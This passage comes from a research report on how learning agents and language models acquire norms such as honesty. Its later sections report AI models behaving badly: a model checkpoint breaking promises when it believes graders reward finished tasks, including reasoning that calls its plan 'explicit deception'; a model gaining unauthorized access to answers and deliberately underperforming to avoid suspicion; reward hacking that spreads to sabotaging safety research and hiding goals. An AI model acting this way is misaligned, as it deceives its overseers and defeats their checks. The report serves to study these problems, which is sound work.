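U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. While the caregiver is there, the agent learns from real approval and stores it as training examples for the network. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions take the place of the approval.

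This agent kept reaching the goal as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. The ordinary learner's value function also predicts reward, but the learner keeps correcting those predictions against the rewards it receives, whereas the internal model's predictions themselves count as reward. The network also learns only from approval stored during the first phase, so it doesn't learn from the caregiver's later silence that the goal is worthless. Byrnes's theory of imagined approval similarly needs the brain to stop updating a predictor at the right times, which the programmers arranged in this simulation.

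Stored approval also helped the agent with harder tasks. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and let it keep learning for another 6,000 episodes on grids with five obstacles. They scored it by the reward the caregiver would have given it on 100 new episodes. The agent did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and its score didn't differ significantly from that of an agent still receiving the caregiver's real rewards. This is probably because predicting whether one move deserves approval is easier than predicting a whole sequence of moves that leads to the goal. If the prediction still holds in a new setting, the agent can find the route by trial and error.

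In another task, the learner could help another agent by moving a boulder that blocked its path to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the learner only when the other agent reached the square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver after 2,400 episodes. The ordinary learner then stopped helping, while the one with the internal model continued, even on new grids.

The internal model can also keep rewarding the wrong behavior, so a rising internal reward does not show that the agent is doing well. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on one twelfth of the usual data, internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the goal less often. It had learned to move in loops that the network mistakenly rewarded.

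These experiments show that external approval can produce a self-sustaining motive if the designer adds a part that stores approval and releases it as reward. The ordinary learner had the same kind of upbringing and developed no such motive. The designer also has to make approval rewarding by including Rₛ in the agent's total reward.

None of this tests an inner-state norm, because the caregiver rewards only visible events on the grid. An agent can't appear to reach the green square without reaching it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a related ambiguity in the helping task. A real caregiver might praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, and a simple learner would then come to value moving boulders. Praise for an apology has the same problem, since a child's internal model could keep rewarding the words whether or not the child felt regret.

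### Groups that punish

In most communities, people learning a norm also help enforce it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) simulated groups in which the norm itself could emerge from the agents' behavior.

In one of their two games, 16 agents gather red, green and blue berries. Each color grows faster as its share of the field increases, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the agents have different tastes. Half get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Agents can also zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If the target is zapped again before the mark fades, it loses 10 points.

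All the agents can see a record of who zapped whom, and of who had the chance but didn't. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish the agent in view. It gets a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for punishing when the classifier doesn't. Agents get no bonus for obeying the norm, but they learn to obey because the others zap them if they don't.

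Over 20 runs, groups with these classifiers were more likely than groups of ordinary learners to converge on one color, and they earned more total reward even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The classifiers also helped over 10 runs of the other game, in which groups had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and increased in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped.

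The norms weren't always good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus reinforces it.

In these simulations, the designers supply the motive to enforce norms, and the agents learn to comply because of the sanctions. Their compliance therefore looks like following an incentivized norm. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test how long compliance would last once punishment stopped.

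They found that the classifier had to stop learning partway through training. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. They couldn't establish why, but one possibility is that once enforcement succeeds and nobody does the forbidden thing, the classifier receives no more examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves. Like the internal model of the absent caregiver, this classifier keeps what it has learned only because it stops learning. It therefore can't adapt if the norm later needs to change, which is the dilemma Byrnes describes for human feelings about honesty.

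In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed the rules in advance to study how agents learn to follow and enforce them. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point for each of the other berries. Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because so much happened before the poison took effect.

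In another condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it immediately marked the agent with a color change that the others could see but the agent itself couldn't. An agent that zapped an unmarked agent lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, it still lost 35, but the zapper gained 15. A final condition kept this taboo and added one on a harmless berry.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with taboos. Agents in both learned to avoid the poison, but for part of the training the groups with the pointless extra rule earned more. Their advantage was statistically significant in three of ten successive stretches of training, and in two of those three after correcting for the ten comparisons.

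The extra taboo helped because agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to comply. Chasing and zapping a marked agent takes the same skills whichever taboo it broke, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. As they get better at punishing, the consequences of breaking any rule become clearer. Among populations with one taboo, those that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With both taboos, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and not statistically significant.

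The term "silly rules" for such norms comes from earlier theoretical work. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) showed formally that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs if the rules do not themselves reduce payoffs. The harmless berry is useful for studying internalization because eating it has no bad natural effects, so any reluctance to eat it must come from the reactions of other agents.

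### Agents that infer the rule

An agent can also learn a norm by working out what rule would explain other agents' behavior. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates this with norm-augmented Markov games, in which each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests except where a shared norm stops them.

Suppose an agent sees others walk past ripe apples on someone else's land. They would do this 20 percent of the time if there were no rule against taking the apples, and 90 percent of the time if there were. An agent that starts out thinking the rule has a 5 percent chance of existing should raise this to about 83 percent after three independent sightings, even if it never sees anyone punished.

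The agent's reward for an act that would break one possible norm is, in simplified form,

reward = own gain − (probability that the norm exists) × (cost of breaking it)

If a lie gains 1 franc and breaking the honesty norm costs 2, an agent that is 80 percent sure the norm exists expects to lose 0.60 francs by lying. An agent that is only 40 percent sure expects to gain 0.20. The agent learns the probability that the norm exists, but the designer sets the cost of breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say their experiments concern how agents learn what the norms are and leave open what motivates agents to comply, partly because designers can often give machines that motivation.

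In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river when it was more than 30 percent polluted. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms. Over 13 runs, it learned most of the real ones within 300 steps. Model-free learners in earlier research had needed millions of steps.

It also accepted many norms that the others weren't following. By the end, it had accepted 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real, which works out to roughly four real norms and nine mistaken ones. Some of the mistaken norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the newcomer inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 percent polluted, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty.

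One of the missed norms is especially relevant to inner states. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they often couldn't reach the cleaner in time. The newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty, and its final confidence in the norm averaged only 40 percent. To do better, it would have had to distinguish farmers who tried and failed to pay from those who never tried. A norm about sincerity or good faith would raise this problem much more often.

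Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with new ones that had to learn the norms from the others. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to particular roles tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, because newcomers had few examples to learn from. In a separate test, three agents that started without any norms gradually agreed on some without any punishment. Many of these norms served no purpose, probably because the built-in cost of breaking norms sustains useless ones too.

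*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that makes the newcomer's task harder. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape of line to form, while it runs errands in a simulated café or shop. A red X appears over any agent that breaks the norm. After those 200 steps, the newcomer repeats its errands in new situations without feedback.

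Claude Opus 5, the best of the language models tested, completed its errands without violating a norm 55.3 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0 percent of the time, but 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so finding the norm was much harder than following it. Two versions of an ordinary reinforcement learner, trained from scratch for a million steps on each norm, succeeded 8.0 and 12.7 percent of the time.

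The language models learned mostly from their own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after being penalized itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, either alone or in combination with learning from their own mistakes. Li and colleagues also trained a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' moves. This raised its success on unfamiliar norms from zero to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from others' behavior.

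An agent that can learn norms only from its own penalties will have difficulty learning norms about inner states, such as sincerity, because other people rarely notice insincerity. Better inference would help it discover these norms, but wouldn't give it a motive to follow them when no one will object.

### From calculation to internalization

Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, tried to build the change of motive into an agent. Their agent, EMIL-I-A, begins by following a norm only when it expects punishment for breaking it. It also tracks the norm's salience, a number between 0 and 1 representing how important the norm seems in the group.

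A norm's salience rises when the agent or its neighbors comply, and falls when the agent breaks the norm or sees violations go unpunished. Punishment with a statement of the norm raises salience three times as much as punishment alone. This fits Hoffman's view that explanations matter when parents discipline a child, but the programmers chose the weights themselves, drawing on psychological research.

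The agent internalizes the norm when the norm's salience passes a threshold and the agent has weighed the costs and benefits a set number of times. After that, it complies without weighing them. If salience later falls far enough, it starts weighing them again.

Andrighetto and colleagues tested this with 100 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that punished a defector lost 1 unit, and the defector lost 4. Ten of the agents were educators, who told others about the norm. The rest were a mix of EMIL-I-A agents and ordinary reinforcement learners, in proportions that varied between simulations.

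Punishment became impossible at step 600. Cooperation remained stable when most agents could internalize the norm. When few could, the ordinary learners began to defect. This lowered the norm's salience until the others went back to calculating and defected too. Internalization in this model therefore depends on what other agents do, much as compliance does in Bicchieri's theory.

Andrighetto and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't account for internalization, because it leaves compliance dependent on outside enforcement. The collapse of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary learner supports this argument. The agent with the internal reward model is a counterexample, although it needed an addition to the usual design.

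Their program also doesn't match their theory. They define internalization as acquiring a new goal that the agent pursues for its own sake, but the internalized norm in the simulation is a routine that the agent carries out without considering alternatives. In Morris and Cushman's terms, the norm has changed which options the agent considers, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner put the norm in the reward. An agent with a routine doesn't need to like cooperation, and would have no reason to look for new ways to cooperate in an unfamiliar game.

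*Punish and Voice* (2013) describes a related model in which compliance depends on both salience and self-interested calculation. It compares the simulated agents with people who played the same game in a laboratory. A good match would make the explanation plausible, but it couldn't show that people's motives have this structure, because different motives can lead to the same contributions.

### When nobody can see the violation

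Most of these agents learned in worlds where others could easily detect a violation. A simulated caregiver notices everything when present. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents take on the color of the last thing they planted or cleaned, and in *NormGym* the sanction is immediate and public. Some of the results are still relevant to secrecy.

Köster and colleagues took agents out of their groups at various points in training and put each one alone in a room with only a single berry. They measured how long each agent took to approach the berry, up to a limit of 30 steps. Agents from groups with the pointless taboo learned to avoid the harmless berry even there, where no one could punish them for eating it.

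The agents complied with no one watching, but the researchers had switched off learning during the test, so an agent that ate the berry couldn't learn that eating it was safe. The agents may also never have learned that being alone made a difference, since other agents had always been around during training. If learning had continued, agents that occasionally ate the berry would have earned 4 points each time without punishment, and the avoidance should have faded, just as the ordinary learner's visits to the green square did.

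Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of anonymity in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Groups of five people or five simulated agents collected apples that grew only if someone cleaned a nearby river. In one condition, players had different colors and could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the other, players couldn't tell the others apart or track their contributions.

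The designers gave the agents a concern for reputation:

added reward = −α × (amount by which the agent cleans less than average) − β × (amount by which it cleans more)

with α between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. With middling values, an agent that falls 2 units below the average loses 5.4, while one that exceeds it by 2 units loses only 0.36.

Hughes and colleagues compared 120 people with 120 agents in each condition. Both cleaned much less, and collected fewer apples, when anonymous. When identifiable, both tended to take turns cleaning. The match is consistent with people cleaning for the sake of their reputations, though Hughes and colleagues accept that other models might fit as well. The agents' behavior also follows fairly directly from their design, because their added reward relied on information about contributions, which the researchers corrupted in the anonymous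 condition.

Hughes and colleagues expect anonymity to have no effect on agents built to dislike unequal rewards, because such agents don't need to know who did what. So whether cooperation continues when agents are anonymous may depend largely on which motive the designer adds.

With an internal reward model, a motive that began as a response to sanctions could outlast them. Baum and colleagues doubt that deeper internalization is the remedy for conditional compliance, and recommend designs that make violations impossible. But internalization might help in the simplified die case, where a speaker gains 1 franc by lying, and an inspector checks 30 percent of reports and fines liars 5 francs. If the speaker's internal model learns to predict these fines, and its predictions still count as reward after the inspector has left for good, they could continue to deter lying.

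If nothing warns the speaker of a check, the model can only learn the average fine for a lie, which is 1.50 francs. Every later lie brings 1 − 1.50 = −0.50 francs, so the speaker stays honest no matter how long the inspector is gone. But if a reliable light shows when the inspector is on duty, the model learns to predict a fine of 5 francs when the light is on and none when it is off. After the inspector leaves, the light stays off, so the model predicts no fine and every lie brings a full franc.

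The same idea could apply to a norm about inner states, such as the norm that reports should match beliefs. An ordinary learner learns to dislike violations, but the dislike fades after the fines stop. The dislike would last if the learner had an internal model whose inputs included the speaker's belief, even though the inspector had never observed a belief. It would also apply to a lie that happened to be true.

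Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's network receives only the state of a grid and the agent's moves, so their experiment doesn't test this. The outcome would also depend on what else the network could detect. If the speaker knew what the inspector's record would show, that record would predict fines better than the speaker's own belief. The lasting penalty would then apply to contradicting the record, and the speaker would fail the camera test.

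## Language models rewarded for what they say and do

The simulated agents in the previous section had to learn what a norm was from rewards and from one another. Language models begin reinforcement learning after training on a huge amount of human writing, much of it about promises, lies and regret. This earlier training makes them far better at representing inner-state norms, but it also makes it hard to tell what they learned from the reward rather than from the text.

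### Text first, reward second

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its error is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "I broke your vase and I'm so" and the next token is "sorry", a model that gave "sorry" a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 has an error of 0.11. Training adjusts the model to reduce this error.

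Language models are rewarded for what they say and do, not for feeling sorry. But keeping track of what a liar believed helps a model predict a novel in which one character catches another in a lie. A pretrained model can therefore represent the difference between a lie and a mistake before it has received any reward.

Developers then usually finetune the model (train it further) on examples of good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning. A grader scores what the model writes and does, so the reward is usually external. The grader may be another model or a program that checks whether code passes its tests.

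If such a model is later honest when nobody is checking, its honesty could have come from the text it read. The reward may only have made it behave more often like the honest people in that text. The simulation of identical-looking motives showed that reward can amplify whichever motive was already more common. Geodesic therefore concentrate on a model's state just before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

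Researchers can't easily remove the pretraining text, because a model without it could hardly hold a conversation about honesty. But they can compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. These checkpoints share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from something that happened later.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

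A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

Describing the grader in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models often suspect a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. The researchers instead instilled each belief about the grader by finetuning models on about 4,600 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. The documents covered only what the grader rewarded, not how AI models responded, so the models couldn't just copy a described response.

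The first beliefs concerned coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and either is acceptable. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like them. Højmark and colleagues found this kind of inference in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

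They therefore taught each model two opposing preferences. One copy learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

If the two rates are 70 and 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero no matter how many comprehensions it writes, and a model that follows users' preferences has a negative gap.

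To check the method, the researchers built three models that each tried to please a known party, either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the grader-pleasing model, the gap between grader and users on comprehensions was 81 points. The method did less well with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly toward the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original model already favored the grader and the training to please users had the weakest effect of the three.

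### A promise that depends on the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairings of four authorities, and the two directions of each conflict. The fourth authority was an invented European regulation. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and smaller or mixed on the other two.

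Keeping a promise is a social norm, unlike following a coding style. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

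| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

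The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. So learning that the grader wanted finished tasks had little effect, perhaps because the model already expected graders to care about them. Learning that the grader wanted honesty had a large effect. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents discussed honesty and so brought it to mind.

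Much of the promise-keeping seems to have been compliance with an incentivized norm, like that of a driver who slows down where she expects police. The copy that broke its promise only 9 percent of the time would have looked trustworthy on its own, but comparing it with its twin makes that interpretation doubtful.

The test counts broken promises, so a model that promised sincerely and later gave in to temptation would get the same score as one that never meant to keep its promise. One published transcript shows a promise made in bad faith. In its reasoning, the late checkpoint plans to make the promise and then use the tool, and calls this "explicit deception". The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such planning was.

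Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning those beliefs. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from other developers. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. When they suppressed it, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

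### How far the result extends

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so we can't infer from them how the released model behaves. Models also recalled the planted beliefs poorly in some settings, which could hide a gap. A late checkpoint might absorb documents better than an early one, or think for longer, giving it more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues considered several explanations of this kind and judged none sufficient. The small changes in conflicts between other authorities also count against these explanations, because better absorption should have enlarged those gaps too.

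A reward-seeking model need not behave badly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means scoring well by doing something the designers didn't intend. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it has no representation of a grader. A model that considers faking its test results and holds back because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. This model behaves like the speaker in the die case who sees that the inspector's light is on.

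But the two often go together. Redwood Research had separately trained versions of two open models to cheat on tests. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, which seems to have learned the cheating less firmly.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on problems with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, or its graders may have been harder to exploit, but one failed replication isn't enough to determine which difference mattered.

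### How a trait spreads during training

A theory of which traits spread, and why, might explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on several models and training setups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

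A simple case shows where a prediction like this comes from. Suppose a model has 60 rounds of training to divide equally among N kinds of task. On each kind it can use a habit that works only there, or it can work out what the grader wants. A round of practice doubles how often the model uses the habit on that kind of task. The general strategy spreads more slowly, gaining half a doubling from each round on the same kind of task. But it also gains an eighth of a doubling from each round on any other kind, because reasoning about graders carries over. After 60 rounds,

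doublings of a habit = 60 ÷ N

doublings of the general strategy = 30 ÷ N + 7.5 × (N − 1) ÷ N

| Kinds of task | Doublings of each habit | Doublings of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 15 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 2 | 8.25 |

The difference between the columns determines which strategy gains on the other. With one kind of task, the habit grows much faster. With five, they grow equally fast, and with more than five, the general strategy grows faster. If the model starts out using the general strategy 1/32 as often as the habit, the general strategy is five doublings behind and catches up when there are 15 kinds of task. The general strategy grows less as the tasks become more varied, but the habits' growth falls much more because each gets so little practice.

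The result depends on the carry-over. Without it, the general strategy would gain only 30 ÷ N doublings and never catch up. The calculation also ignores that rare strategies start very slowly under some training rules. In the more detailed model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even on a single kind of task if it scores better from the beginning or improves faster.

The calculation isn't specific to graders. A reader of *Physics of RL* remarked that arithmetic probably carries over between tasks too, and arithmetic isn't reward-seeking. Telling the truth could spread in the same way if it were rewarded on most tasks. But if the grader misses some lies that earn more reward than the truth, a learner that works out what the grader rewards will earn more than an honest one on those tasks and as much on the others. Varied training with flawed graders would then favor the learner that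 lies selectively, as in Byrnes's argument.

### The same reward, different lessons

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) shows that a model can learn more from a reward than the behavior that earned it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where they knew the cheats would work. One cheat made a program quit early with a success signal, so the tests appeared to have passed.

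The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about hiding its own goals. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then apparently taught it to behave well only in some settings, since it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

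In some training runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable, for example because it would help the researchers understand their tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts and still earned reward for it, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. This technique is now called inoculation prompting.

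The reward and the rewarded act were much the same in both cases. But a model that cheats without permission is doing something it has good reason to think its developers don't want, while one that cheats with permission is doing as it was told. One way to think about this, described in *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), is that rewarding a behavior strengthens whatever motive produced it at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on.

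To see how this could work, suppose that without permission to cheat, 80 of every 100 early cheats come from a readiness to break rules and 20 from misunderstanding the task. With permission, 10 come from a readiness to break rules and 90 from following the instruction. Every cheat earns the same reward, whatever its motive, so training mostly strengthens the readiness to break rules in the first model and obedience in the second. Both models end up cheating constantly, but they bring different motives to other tasks.

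The same reasoning applies to good behavior. Rewarding honest answers might strengthen a concern for the listener, a wish to look good, or a habit of guessing what the grader wants, depending on which of these produced the honest answers. This gives developers some influence over motives even when they can reward only outputs, but the reward alone doesn't determine what the model will learn.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that could do about equally well in training. A model might want a high score for the whole episode, or it might want each action to be reinforced, regardless of the others. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is common for language models, these two motives lead to the same behavior. A model might instead want developers to choose it for deployment, or it might have several narrower drives that together happen to score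 well.

Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting only partly prevents the problem and can still have unwanted effects. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* makes a related proposal for influencing which bad motive a model learns, on the assumption that flawed rewards will teach it one. It suggests preparing the model so that any cheating it learns strengthens a fairly harmless kind of reward-seeking instead of, say, a desire for long-term power. This is meant to limit the damage, and a model with such a motive would still treat honesty as a means to a score.

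### Rewards for good conduct

Other researchers have rewarded good conduct directly and looked for it in new situations. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi (2025) used moral rewards to train a small language model to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One reward was rule-based and penalized the model for defecting against a player who had cooperated on the previous move. Another was utilitarian and increased with the two players' combined score.

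Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. If the model is rewarded only for its own payoff, it gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If it also receives a penalty of 3 for breaking the rule, it loses 2. Under the utilitarian reward, it also loses 2, because defecting reduces the total from 6 to 4. Either moral reward therefore reverses the incentive to defect.

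The training worked, and it could also undo a selfish strategy that the model had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games with different payoffs, which is evidence that the model had learned more than a response to one game.

Tennant and colleagues call their rewards intrinsic because the designers add them to the game's payoffs. In this report's terms they are external, since they depend only on the players' moves. A model that cooperates out of goodwill would earn the same reward as one that has learned which move the trainer penalizes. Both might also cooperate in the new games, because a rule against betraying cooperators is easy to apply to any game with similar choices. To help distinguish them, the researchers could tell the model that the penalty no longer applies, or continue training with only the ordinary payoffs and see how quickly cooperation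 fades.

OpenAI has tried something similar on a larger scale, with norms closer to honesty. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh and colleagues placed models in realistic scenarios and rewarded them for traits such as truthfulness, openness about their own thinking, and willingness to accept correction. The models then improved on several other tests of alignment.

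OpenAI did not publish the details of its scenarios, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own and used them to train the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Training lasted 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 attempts in all. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and on general alignment tests. It also better resisted prompts meant to make it take on a harmful character. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that newer models had less room to improve and that the synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach them much.

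These results are good evidence that the trained behavior is reliable, because it spread well beyond the rewarded examples. They are weaker evidence that the model cares about the norms it follows. A model that had come to value truthfulness would do well on the new tests, but so would one that had learned that graders favor truthful answers, since the tests have graders too. Resistance to harmful characters is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that the behavior persists under pressure to act differently. But a reward-seeking model might also resist that pressure, if it recognized that a grader would want it to.

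### Training with reasons

Hoffman thought that children internalize a norm more fully when parents explain how their behavior affects others. Two developers now take a similar approach with language models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organizes its guidance around five values, including honesty, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

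Like explicit instructions to a child, such texts can convey a norm about inner states even though a grader cannot check whether the model follows it. If a model trained on them came to care about sincerity, however, the texts would be a large part of the reason. That result would support the view that a learner can adopt such a norm through instruction, but it would not show whether external reward could have produced it.

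In an earlier experiment, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles against covert action, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. In new situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement. According to Højmark and colleagues, the training carried over significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders while learning.

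To compare reasons with rules, researchers would need to train matched copies of a model on the same rewarded examples. They would also give one copy the rule "don't state falsehoods" and tell another that people depend on it for an accurate picture. They would then test both on a case that satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose, such as the advertisement that uses a true but misleading statistic. If only the second copy objected, the reason would have changed what the model learned. The researchers would still have to vary what both copies believed about the grader, because the second might only have learned that graders dislike misleading statistics.

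### Separating an internalized norm from a well-learned one

The contrastive method gives the most direct test of whether a model has internalized honesty. Researchers use documents to teach the model that graders reward convenient lies. Its reports should change little if it has internalized honesty, but they should change if it is seeking reward. The late o3 checkpoint failed this test badly. A pass would be harder to interpret, because a model would also pass if it had a rigid habit of truthful reporting or had not absorbed the planted belief. Researchers can check whether it absorbed the belief by asking it about the grader and by confirming that the same documents change its coding style.

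They could adapt the camera test to rule out a simple copying habit. Suppose a model works out from several clues that a machine failed at noon, but knows that the official log gives the time as one o'clock. Someone asks when it thinks the failure happened. A model that wants to agree with the grader's record will answer one o'clock, as will a model with a habit of copying from logs. The honest answer is noon, which the model has to infer, so a simple habit of repeating what is in front of it won't produce that answer.

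Another test would start with a model that tells the truth in 99 percent of its reports and puts text in single quotes in 99 percent of its code. Researchers would then reward one copy for lying and another copy, by the same amount, for using double quotes. If only frequency and reward mattered, the two behaviors should change at about the same speed. If honesty lasted much longer, something other than practice would be protecting it, perhaps other values that lying conflicts with. If honesty disappeared just as fast, that would suggest it was only a habit.

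None of these tests removes the influence of pretraining. To test a norm that pretraining could not have taught, researchers could invent one about an inner state, such as using the word "marrow" in an answer only when at least 90 percent sure of that answer. They could measure the model's confidence separately by offering it bets, and reward its use of the word based on whether its answers were correct. Developers would then know that the model had learned the norm from the reward. If the model still used "marrow" only when it was confident, even after learning that graders now rewarded the word in every answer, this would be unusually good evidence that external reward can create a lasting motive to follow a norm about an inner state. Pretraining would still have supplied the idea of confidence, and perhaps a general respect for rules.

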